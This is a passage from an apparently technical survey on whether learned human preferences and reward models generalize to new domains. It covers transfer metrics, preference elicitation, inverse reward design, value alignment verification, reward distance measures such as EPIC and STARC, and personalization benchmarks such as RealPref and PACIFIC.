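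source gain = student's accuracy on the source − teacher's accuracy on the source

target gain = student's accuracy on the target − teacher's accuracy on the target

net transfer = target gain − max(0, −source gain)

Net transfer is the student's gain in the new domain minus any loss in the source domain, so a method can't score well by making the student better in the new domain but worse in the source domain.

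The researchers compared four ways of training the student. Plain training copies the teacher's labels. Confidence-based training favors the student's own confident predictions over the teacher's labels. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons that help the weak one choose labels. The researchers' own method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty when the student's internal representations move far from where they were before training.

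| Training data → test data | Models and method | Source gain | Target gain | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | Qwen, ANCHOR | 2.75 | 8.96 | 8.96 |
| Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | Llama, plain | 3.09 | 0 | 0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic Harmless | Qwen, confidence-based | 1.23 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | Qwen, ANCHOR | 0.33 | −2.61 | −2.61 |
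| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | Llama, SEAM | −15.67 | 9.95 | −5.72 |

In the second row, the student clearly outperformed its teacher in-domain but did not improve in other domains. SEAM's result in the last row would look like the best transfer if the researchers had reported only the target gain. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it did not prevent the failure in the fourth row, and changing the strength or position of the penalty did not help.

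An older measure gives the third row a startling score. It expresses the student's gain as a share of the gap between the teacher and a "ceiling", a strong model trained on the original labels:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher) = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 1537.5%

The student scored 1537.5% even though it was only 1.23 points better than its teacher, because the ceiling was only 0.08 points above the teacher. That gap is about one pair in a test set of 1,222, and the teacher's and ceiling's accuracies varied by more than 0.4 points between training runs. If the ceiling had been 0.16 points lower, the same student would have scored −1537.5%. Normalized transfer error can mislead in a similar way when some method fits the new domain almost perfectly, so reporting the differences alongside any ratio is safer.

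Le and colleagues also asked how much of the students' shortfall in new domains came from the weak teacher. They compared each student's accuracy in a new domain with that of a strong model trained on that domain's own labels. ANCHOR students fell short by 5.45 points on average. A strong model trained on the source's original labels still fell short by 5.22 points, so the teacher's weaker labels added only 0.23. With plain training, the weak labels added 1.15. A better teacher would therefore have closed little of the gap. In the fourth row, for example, a strong Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels got 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, below even the small teacher's 59.4%.

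The gains should also be compared with a simpler baseline. People preferred the longer answer in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, so always picking the longer answer would score about 59%. The plain Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored lower than that, at 54.4%, but this counts as a target gain of 1.46 because its teacher scored even lower.

The same rule would score about 56% on each of the other two helpfulness datasets, so it would transfer among all three while measuring only length. Testing on other datasets can expose a cue that belongs to one of them, such as the writing styles that reward models memorized in PRISM, but not a cue that works in all of them. ANCHOR's results have the same limitation. The method keeps a student close to its original state, and GENIES suggests that some misleading habits start there. Le and colleagues do not claim that drifting representations are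 the only cause of failure, and their datasets differ in too many ways to show whether they are. Testing on pairs in which the shorter answer is better would at least show whether length explains the gains.

### When the next domain is unlike the others

Any forecast from these tests assumes that future domains resemble the sampled ones. Even if the three helpfulness datasets were a random sample, a transfer to a fourth dataset would be guaranteed only a (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 50%, chance of doing no worse than the worst of the six transfers among the three. Raising that guarantee to 90% would take 19 domains.

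Researchers also tend to use datasets that are public and convenient, so the datasets in these studies are not a random sample. The 15 shifts in the GENIES benchmark were chosen partly because models did badly on them, so average performance across them is a poor guide to how a model would do on an ordinary new task. In the lottery study, 30 of the 44 groups came from a single paper. When Andrews and colleagues counted each of the 14 papers as one domain, the economic models still transferred better, but with so few domains the 81% guarantee fell to about 64%.

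Their method can allow for a limited mismatch. Suppose the tester is willing to assume that any kind of domain is at most Γ times more or less common in future than in the sample. The tester then reweights the observed errors in every way this permits and takes the highest limit that results. The guarantee becomes

τ × (n − r) / (n + Γ²)

With Γ at 2, the lottery study's 90.8% falls to 85.1%, and the limit itself may be much higher. But no value of Γ covers a kind of domain that could never have been in the sample.

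Andrews and colleagues give McFadden's forecast for BART as an example of this problem. Commuting before a new rail system opens and commuting afterwards are not two draws from the same collection, so errors measured on existing bus routes and roads do not guarantee how large the errors will be for the trains. Their method would apply with records from many cities, each containing a forecast made before a new line opened and a count of passengers afterwards. For the traveller's heating, the tester would need records from other people, showing which heating system the assistant predicted each would choose, based on their travel choices, and which system they then bought.

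## Choosing questions and tests with new environments in view

To predict which heating system the traveller would choose, the assistant could question the traveller before the choice comes up, as well as use records of other people's purchases. People soon tire of questions, so the assistant should pick the few whose answers will matter most in the situations ahead.

### Questions that divide the surviving readings

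The first ten trips are consistent with a range of preferences, from caring only about money (b = 0) to caring only about emissions (b = 0.5). If the assistant treats all of these as equally likely, it will book the flight on the eleventh trip, with a 36% chance of being wrong. Suppose it can first ask about one imaginary trip, and the traveller answers without error.

| Would you take the train if it ... | Chance of a yes | Information about the weights | Chance of then getting the eleventh trip wrong |
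|---|---|---|---|
| were cheaper and cleaner than the flight? | 100% | 0 bits | 36% |
| cost 50 euros more and saved 100 kg? | 50% | 1 bit | 14% |
| cost 45 euros more and saved 50 kg? | 36% | 0.94 bits | 0% |

A question is useful only if the remaining readings predict different answers to it. They all predict a yes to the first question, so asking it would reveal nothing. The second splits the possibilities evenly and reveals the most about the weights. But the third sets the same price on a kilogram of emissions as the eleventh trip does (0.90 euros), so its answer settles the choice on that trip. An assistant looking for the most informative question in general would ask the second, which might be better if many different trips lay ahead.

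In an experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the wording of the question people answered when comparing two paths in a game. The results suggest that wording can also affect how well the learned reward performs.

### Choosing which environment to watch

When the evidence comes from demonstrations, the system can choose the environments in which it observes the person. Demonstrations under different dynamics reveal different parts of the person's reward function, and setting up a new environment often costs much less than a skilled person's time. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change an object's weight or friction. Villin and colleagues worked out how to choose the next environment.

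Their method first measures how much each environment reveals about a given change in the weights. An environment is informative about a change if that change would noticeably alter the person's best behaviour there. The gain from an environment P is then the largest value, over all possible changes v, of

(information P gives about v) / (information already collected about v)

The traveller's choices at home show only the value of a + 2b, so they cannot reveal a change that raises b by 0.1 and lowers a by 0.2. In a country where emissions are 2.1 times the price, choices depend on a + 2.1b, which this change would raise by only 0.01. In a country where emissions are half the price, choices depend on a + 0.5b, which it would lower by 0.15. Information grows with the square of the difference, so a choice in the second country gives about 225 times as much information about this change, other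 things being equal.

The method first cycles through all the available environments, because the gains depend on the person's true weights and the system needs a reasonable estimate of those weights to calculate them. After this first pass, it always asks for a demonstration in the environment with the largest estimated gain, then updates the estimate. Villin and colleagues prove that the possible loss from using the current estimate in an environment is at most proportional to that environment's gain, so the method chooses the environment where its current estimate might do worst.

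The guarantee concerns the worst loss across all the available environments. With n rounds of m demonstrations each, and leaving out logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of

d* × d / (n × m)

where d is the number of independent combinations of weights that the environments can reveal, and d* is a similar number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The number of environments affects only the length of the first pass. If the system kept cycling through them instead, the analysis would guarantee only a bound with the number of environments in place of d, which is much worse when most of them are redundant. The result requires that the first pass use no more than half the demonstrations and that the batches not be too large. It extends to environments outside the available set, apart from the error that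 comes from weights none of the available ones reveal.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues used a simulated expert and 100 generated mazes with three goals of different value. Choosing by gain from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. The full two-phase method used the first third of its 100 demonstrations on the first pass and took about 60 to catch up with the gain-only version. The guarantee therefore does not cover the version that achieved the fivefold saving. Villin and colleagues take these results as a sign that their first pass is longer than necessary.

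The rule often picked mazes in which every goal was walled off. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the other squares were worth the same.

The benefit of choosing environments depends on how they differ. When all ten environments revealed the same things, choosing between them made no difference. When some were much more distinctive than others, the two-phase method's worst loss in 1,000 new environments was about 30% lower than with cycling. These results come from small simulated worlds.

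### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A person can also state what they want directly. An engineer does this by writing a reward function for a robot, and a traveller does it by telling the assistant to book whatever is cheapest. But people give such instructions with certain situations in mind. If the traveller was thinking of trains and flights, the instruction is weak evidence that they would accept a 20-hour coach journey to save 5 euros.

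Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this observation into a method. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment the designer has in mind:

P(stated reward, given the true one) ∝ exp(β × true reward that the stated one would earn there)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot works backwards from the stated reward to a probability for each possible true reward. If two possible rewards would lead to the same behaviour in the original environment, the statement is equally good evidence for both, even if the designer wrote down one of them.

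In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training map contains none. The robot would have behaved the same way on that map whatever weight she gave lava, so it should treat lava's value as unknown.

Being uncertain about lava is not enough to make the robot avoid it. Suppose the robot can cross one square of lava and arrive in 4 steps, or go round it in 10, and each step costs 1 point. The robot considers three possible values for the lava square:

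| Value of the lava square | Crossing | Going round |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +3 | −1 | −10 |
| Average | −9.7 | −10 |
| Worst case | −24 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average reward walks into the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case. In their simulations this robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, heading for the target that both recognised. The method did worse when the stated reward applied to the labels of a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the raw readings, so the robot had more difficulty finding weights on the readings that would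 produce the same behaviour as the stated reward.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, since a reward means something only in comparison with another. If the robot treats its starting position as worth the same under every possible reward, it tends to stay put when its estimates vary widely. Of the several reference points the researchers tested, the average features from the training map worked best, perhaps because the new maps were mostly like the old one.

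The robot's caution is indiscriminate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. Similarly, a booking assistant that avoids everything unfamiliar would be safe but would never suggest a new sleeper train to a traveller. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to doing better. The experiments also used simulated designers, and the method can consider only rewards that its features can express.

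### Letting a language model ask

The methods described so far choose from a fixed list of questions or environments, but a language model can make up its own questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their answers to cases the interview had not covered. They call this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE).

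The experiment had 388 participants and covered three domains. The model had to learn which online articles a person would want to read, when the person thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text looked like valid email addresses. It asked some participants open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or questions about edge cases it had invented. Others spent the time writing a description of their preferences, and some in the article domain labelled existing examples.

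The main score was the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. Interviews beat the written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat descriptions in all three domains, though the study was too small to show that the difference in the moral domain was real. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

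People also overestimated how complete their written descriptions were. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.3 for articles and 5.4 for stealing bread. After judging the test cases, they lowered these ratings to 3.9 and 4.8. The two questions were worded differently, which may account for some of the drop. But some judgments also contradicted the descriptions outright. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

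This suggests showing people concrete cases from the target situations before relying on their general statements. A traveller who says "I always put price first" may not have pictured a 20-hour coach journey. The interview itself could change what people want, but Li and colleagues found no such effect when they compared the later judgments of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written descriptions instead.

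GPT-4 was only following a prompt in these interviews. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model to ask better questions by penalising ineffective ones, and adds a second model that turns the conversation into a final response. It achieved state-of-the-art results on standard elicitation tasks, but language models played the users. Li and colleagues also tried simulated users. Results with simulated users predicted which interview methods would work best with real people in the article and email domains, but not in the moral one. They are therefore weak evidence about the preferences that are hardest to state.

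### Misreading the context or misjudging within it

A good interview may reveal that the traveller wants different things on work trips and on holiday. An assistant can then mistake one kind of trip for the other, or identify the trip correctly and still misjudge what the traveller wants. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate these errors.

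Let Δ be the true difference in value between two options, and let Δ̂ be the model's estimate. If c is the true context and ĉ is the one the model infers, then

total error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the error the model would make if given the correct context. The second is the shift in its estimate from getting the context wrong. Suppose the traveller values the train 1 point below the flight on a work trip, so Δ(c) is −1. The assistant would estimate −0.5 if given that context, but it infers that the trip is a holiday and estimates +2. Its total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the preference and 2.5 from misreading the context. A tester can measure the two parts by running each case twice, once with the context stated and once without.

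This only works if reward models use the context. To check, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to create more than 20,000 comparisons in which a change of context reverses the better answer. For example, a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza appears with two contexts, a nutrition project and a business competition. A model that doesn't use the context must score about 50%. An existing reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 74.9% when the context described the user's situation, and 96.2% after further training on such data. The same training raised its score on a separate collection with a similar structure from 67.9% to 78.7%.

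Existing models sometimes failed to follow even blunt instructions. When the context asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor answers higher, the original Mistral model still matched people's ordinary preferences in 65% of cases from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The trained version did so in 52% of cases, which is better but still far from following the instruction.

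In the experiment closest to a transfer test, GPT-4 Turbo answered comparisons as five invented users. It then wrote a profile of each user from a few of those answers, and the trained reward model used the profile to predict the user's choices on new requests.

| What the reward model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No profile | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
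| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

With 32 choices, misreading the user added only about 4 points of error. Nearly 20 points of error remained even with the true profile, so more questions about the user would not have helped much. Some of the remaining error may be noise in the answer key, since GPT-4 Turbo matched its own earlier choices only 73.8% of the time when it scored each answer separately. The users were also invented, and a real person may not fit into a short profile as neatly.

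### A driver's test for values

Testers can question the system as well as the person. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask how few questions it takes to establish that a robot's values match a human's. They compare this to a driving test, which checks only whether a driver is good enough to pass.

In their definition, a robot is ε-value aligned in an environment if, from every starting state, its total reward under the human's reward function is within ε of the best possible. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

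Suppose the traveller would pay up to 1 euro to save a kilogram of emissions. Five trips are coming up, on which the cleaner option costs an extra 0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 1.50 and 3 euros per kilogram saved. The traveller would take the cleaner option on the first three and the cheaper one on the last two. Any assistant that trades money against emissions at a fixed rate will make all five choices correctly if its rate lies between 0.90 and 1.50. Two questions, about the third and fourth trips, are therefore enough to test any such assistant. With more features, each necessary question corresponds to one face of a many-sided region containing the acceptable weights, which Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope.

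Passing this test gives no evidence about a sixth trip at 1.20 euros per kilogram. But Brown and colleagues prove that a test with two queries can establish ε-value alignment across infinitely many environments. These environments share the same states and human reward, but may differ in their actions, dynamics, discounts and starting points.

The conditions are demanding. The human must be able to write down the reward function. The tester must be free to build any test environment, and each "query" must reveal the robot's entire policy there (what it would do in every state). The robot must also be rational, meaning that it always acts optimally for some reward. The result depends heavily on this last assumption, which lets the tester extrapolate from two environments to all the others. A transfer test of a trained network can't take the assumption for granted, because the purpose of the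 test is to find out whether one stable reward explains the network's behaviour everywhere.

If the tester can see only individual actions, exact verification is impossible even in one environment, because a robot that acts correctly in a state today might do something else there tomorrow. Brown and colleagues offer shortcuts for this case, such as testing the states where a bad action would do the most harm, but a robot that should fail can still pass these tests.

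Most people cannot write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues ask the human to compare pairs of driving manoeuvres in a simulator and build the test from the answers. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these needed only 6 of the 100 comparisons collected. In a pilot with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%. People contradict themselves, and they may care about things that the driving features leave out. Either problem would misplace the boundary of the acceptable region, so the test would fail good robots and pass bad ones.

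A less ambitious standard, from learning theory, is that a system's average error must stay below a set limit on each of several collections of cases. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) discusses work that uses this standard alongside verification. A tester can check the average error by sampling cases, but a system can meet the limit and still fail disastrously in rare cases.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

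A tester who has both the learned reward and the true one can compare the two functions directly, without asking the robot anything. This can reveal errors that don't show in the robot's behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes A best, then B, then C, and a system that has learned the order A, C, B. The system correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite option.

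Subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because two rewards can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour. The researchers' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. It replaces the reward for going from state s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

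where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Anything that shaping adds to the first term, the others take away. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they differ only in shaping, scale or a constant, and 1 if they are exact opposites. EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics. A small distance limits how much a robot can lose by following the learned reward, even in an environment nobody has tested.

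The limit holds only if the sample includes the kinds of steps the robot will take. Gleave and colleagues showed this with Mirage, a reward identical to the true one except for an even bigger prize at a remote spot in a maze. They compared it with a good reward learned from examples.

| Steps used for the comparison | Distance of good learned reward | Distance of Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.036 | 0.017 |
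| An expert's movement | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.026 | 0.397 |

On the first two samples, Mirage looked better than the good learned reward. Only the mixture included enough visits to the remote spot to reveal Mirage's flaw. When the researchers moved the maze's wall and trained new agents, those trained on Mirage scored far lower on the true reward than those trained on the good learned reward (−29.1 against −6.3).

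Later work found other weaknesses in EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that many of EPIC's random steps are unlike anything in the learned reward's training data, so the reward's values for those steps are unreliable. Calculating EPIC exactly also requires the reward of every possible step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this is practical only in small environments.

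Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound on loss depends on the size of the numbers in the reward function. They argue that it should limit the loss as a share of everything the robot could gain or lose, since losing 5 points matters much less when 1,000 are at stake than when only 5 are. They prove that EPIC gives no such limit and that their own family of distances does. A large distance in their family also guarantees that some policy choice would go badly wrong. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

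The drawback of this improvement for anyone interested in transfer is that STARC distances depend on the dynamics. They ignore any movement of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves the average unchanged. The two rewards on the slippery floor would therefore have a distance of 0 there, even though they lead to opposite choices of direction once the floor is dry. Skalse and colleagues answer that the tester can use the dynamics of the new environment instead. That works if the tester knows what the new environment will be. Otherwise, EPIC has the advantage because it doesn't depend on the dynamics.

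Computing any of these distances requires the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest that a benchmark's creators could instead train a reference reward on a very large set of human judgments. If the reference is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the truth is at most ε more than its distance from the reference. They also suggest training many reward models by different methods and seeing which ones cluster together, since a large cluster is more likely to be right. But models all trained on the traveller's first ten trips could agree on "cheap" and still be wrong.

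### When to stop and ask

No test before deployment will cover every case, so a system also needs to recognise when to consult the person. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (2024) treats asking a human as one of the agent's possible actions. The agent never observes the reward it earns, but an answer reduces its uncertainty about the value of its other actions. Asking therefore serves the agent's objective whenever the expected improvement in its later choices exceeds the penalty for asking.

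We can calculate that improvement for the eleventh trip. If the assistant books the flight without asking, there is a 36% chance that the traveller would have preferred the train, and the loss is then 280b − 90 points. Averaged over all the readings, the expected loss is about 8.9 points, where a point is worth a euro to a traveller who cares only about money. The assistant should ask if a question would bother the traveller less than losing 8.9 points. If every price and emission figure were a tenth as large, the chance of a mistake would still be 36%, but the expected loss would be 0.9 points and the question might not be worth the interruption. An assistant that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would treat both trips the same way.

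The answer can also help with later trips, so asking early is more valuable. To test an assistant's judgment about when to ask, a tester can subtract a fixed penalty for each question from the reward its bookings earn. The assistant should score higher than one that always asks and one that never asks.

The calculation goes wrong if the assistant considers too few interpretations of what the traveller wants. If it is certain that the traveller cares only about price, it will calculate no benefit from asking, even if it is wrong. So the tester should also ask the traveller about some of the trips that the assistant booked without checking first.

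## Whether assistants carry a person's preference to new topics

Suppose the traveller has been talking to a chat assistant for months and has mentioned taking trains and buying second-hand furniture to cut emissions. Now they ask it to recommend a washing machine, which they have never discussed. An assistant that had carried the preference over would suggest one that uses little energy. The assistant in this example has only the chat history to use, but assistants can also ask users about their preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* by Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) found that assistants that asked succeeded with simulated users in 32% to 98% of cases, depending on the task.

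If it recommends a machine with a poor energy rating, it may have failed to find the old remarks in a long history. It may have found them but inferred only that the traveller likes trains and old furniture. Or it may have inferred that the traveller cares about the environment and not used this in its answer. A tester can separate these failures by giving the assistant more and more help:

| What the tester supplies | What the assistant still has to do |
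|---|---|
| The whole history | Find the remarks, infer the broader preference and use it |
| Only the relevant remarks | Infer the broader preference and use it |
| The broader preference, in words | Use it |

If the recommendation improves only when the tester states the preference outright, the assistant's problem was inferring it.

### Invented users with linked preferences

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a test built around 100 invented users. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated the material. Each user has ten preferences that come up in conversation and three "generalized" ones that never come up but follow reasonably from the ten. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. Each of the 1,300 preferences has a question to test it.

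The researchers created four versions of the conversations that reveal each of the ten preferences. The user states the preference directly, mentions it while discussing something else, hints at it through devices such as metaphors and rhetorical questions, or describes experiences over several conversations that reveal it only when combined. Unrelated conversations bring the standard history to about 37,000 tokens. The assistant then answers in its own words, and another language model scores the answer from 1 to 5 on whether it shows awareness of the preference, fits it and is useful.

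The assistants did worse on generalized preferences than on those in the history. The researchers then added a reminder to recall and follow the user's preferences. With the reminder, the Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher on generalized preferences than they had without it on preferences in the history. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but not enough to do the same.

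The reminder contains no information about the user, so the assistants that improved must have been able to find and infer some preferences they weren't using. But the reminder would probably help with the original preferences too, so it is fairer to compare the two kinds of preference with the reminder given for both. The reminder also prompts the assistant to mention the preference, which directly raises the awareness score.

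The assistants also had trouble finding the evidence. Scores on the original preferences fell as the history got longer, and fell further when the researchers kept the length the same but moved unrelated conversations to the end, between the evidence and the question. In a small comparison, the researchers either retrieved the five past exchanges most similar to the question for one Qwen3 model or gave it Mem0, a memory system that keeps information across conversations. Both methods gave awareness scores of about 4.5 when users had stated their preferences directly. When users had only described experiences, retrieval scored 3.7 and Mem0 scored 4.3. Retrieval by similarity should be even less useful for generalized preferences, because a question about washing machines has little in common with a remark about trains.

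### Guessing without the history

RealPref also has multiple-choice questions, on which the assistants scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues suspected that some questions gave away the answer, so they ran a blind test, in which the model sees the question and options but not the history. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 56.3% right.

In one question, for example, an invented user who finds gym routines monotonous asks for ways to stay active. The options are community dance events, regular gym classes, a structured home programme and a weightlifting schedule. Three of these are routines, so the dancing stands out even to someone who knows nothing about the user. This tends to happen whenever the preference is a dislike, because all the wrong options share the disliked feature.

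True-or-false questions make this harder by showing one option at a time, such as whether the dance events would suit the user. In the blind test, Gemini got 54.6% of these right, less than 5 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The blind multiple-choice score was similar, but it was 31 points above chance.

When Gemini saw only the relevant conversations, it got at least 95% of the true-or-false questions right, even for the two indirect forms of expression. The original preferences could therefore be inferred. With the standard history, GPT-5 mini got 81.5% on a subset of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 67.9%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that finding the evidence was harder than interpreting it.

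### Preferences that share a personality trait

If a friend finds parties draining and avoids small talk, we can guess they would enjoy a quiet Saturday. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, tested whether language models can generalize in this way, using the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They took PrefEval, an existing set of invented preferences with multiple-choice questions, and labelled each preference and answer option as high or low on a trait. The model never saw the preference each question tested.

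| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No preferences | 46.25% |
| Five preferences reflecting a mixture of traits | 67.50% |
| Five preferences from other domains, reflecting the same trait as the question | 82.50% |
| Trait-matched preferences plus two mismatched ones | 72.92% |

The model scored 46.25% with no preferences and 82.5% with preferences that matched the trait. Of that 36-point rise, 21 points came from showing the model any preferences and only 15 from matching the trait. Irrelevant preferences helped a surprising amount, perhaps because they showed the model what kind of answer scores well. The 46.25% baseline is also well above 25%, so the model could guess many answers without knowing anything about the user.

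Zhao and colleagues then built their own set of 1,200 preferences that covered the traits evenly and had more tempting wrong options. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 25.75% when given no preferences, 29.25% with mixed ones and 63% with trait-matched ones. This is much better evidence that the shared trait helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99.25% with trait-matched preferences.

But the researchers used trait labels to choose which preferences the model saw, and a real assistant has no such labels. When a standard search tool chose from an unlabelled history, Gemma's accuracy fell to 30.25%. Training the tool to look for a shared trait instead of a shared topic raised accuracy to 43%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding the right evidence.

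Gemma also had trouble inferring some traits. When asked to name the trait behind a set of preferences, it was always right if the person was high on the trait, but right at most 40% of the time if they were low on it. For example, it recognised someone who loves novelty much more easily than someone who likes routine. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models reluctant to describe users in ways that sound negative.

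### When the request contains the preference

Models can fail to use a preference even when they don't have to find or infer it. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this in reward models with 1,097 cases. Each case has four answers in different styles and four versions of the request, each best met by a different answer. In one case, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, while a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop calls for a long, casual one.

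This design removes the advantage of many surface cues. A reward model that always favoured the longest answer, for example, would rank the four answers the same way for every version of the request, so it would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best answer 25% of the time.

Of 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that the researchers asked to rank the answers, scored highest at picking the best of four, with 49.27% to Skywork's 49.16%. These best-of-four scores don't reflect a large difference in consistency. When Zhou and Li reworded each request without changing its meaning, Skywork gave the same ranking for all three wordings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

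### The same preference in a different room

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could infer household preferences in simulated buildings in *Inferring the Unspoken*. A model sees three demonstrations of how someone does things, then receives a vague instruction in a new scene, such as "prepare an apple". It must work out which of the person's habits applies, such as washing fruit before cutting it.

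Some models watched video of the demonstrations, while others received symbolic descriptions, which listed the objects and actions without any errors of perception. The researchers compared tests in the same room with tests in which the scene was entirely new. These are the percentages of preferences the models named correctly:

| Model and input | Placement, same room | Placement, new room | Order of tasks, same room | Order of tasks, new room |
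|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, symbolic | 95.0% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, symbolic | 95.2% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 65.9% | 63.3% | 68.2% | 52.1% |

Changing the room made little difference to any of these models' scores on preferences about where to put things or how to handle them. It lowered scores on preferences about the order of tasks, by 16 points for Gemini and 9 or 10 for the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that models given video partly tie a preference to the room where it was shown. That is plausible, but the table compares different models as well as different inputs. Running Gemini on the symbolic descriptions would show how much of the gap comes from the video.

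The researchers also ran the test without the demonstrations. GPT-5.5 still named 82% of the placement preferences, apparently because it could guess them from common sense, such as putting perishable food in the fridge. It named only 18.7% of the ordering preferences, so the ordering results are much better evidence that a model learned something about the person.

Another experiment separated inferring a preference from using it. The score was the number of steps someone would have to add, remove or replace to correct the model's plan.

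| What GPT-5.5 did | Corrections, placement | Corrections, order of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planned directly from the demonstrations | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Stated the preference first, then planned | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Planned after being told the preference | 0.1 | 9.8 |

Nearly all the remaining errors in placement came from inferring the preference incorrectly. Most of the errors in ordering tasks remained even when GPT-5.5 was given the preference. Asking it to state the preference first helped with both, much as the reminder helped the assistants in RealPref.

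### Agreement with stereotypes

In RealPref, GPT-4.1 generated the invented users' preferences, including those the users never mentioned. If it assigns a preference for eco-friendly cleaning supplies to users who buy eco-friendly cosmetics, and another model predicts the same preference, both models may be relying on the same stereotype. A real customer might buy the cosmetics because of sensitive skin and still clean the kitchen with bleach.

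PACIFIC has a similar problem, because its preferences were generated from personality traits. A model that infers the trait is partly reconstructing the instructions that produced the data. Fifteen human annotators, who were told the preference outright, picked the intended option 78% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only related preferences and picked it 99% of the time. The annotators may have been less careful, but the model may also have recognised patterns typical of model-written text.

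Both teams checked their data with people. Guo and colleagues kept a generalized preference only if someone could infer it from the original ones without seeing the answer. Zhao and colleagues gave annotators questions that matched their own dominant trait, and the annotators said they preferred the intended option 91% of the time. These checks show that the links seem reasonable, but many stereotypes also seem reasonable. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because an assistant that misses an obvious link is unlikely to handle subtle ones, while one that gets every obvious link right could still be wrong about real people who don't fit the pattern.

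*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested how well 31 language models could predict 30 real survey respondents' answers to a question about disliking change. Nearly all the models underestimated how much people's answers differed, and they attributed the differences they did predict to the wrong people. They tended to predict that people who described the changes as irrelevant to them would dislike change.

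### An early test with real people

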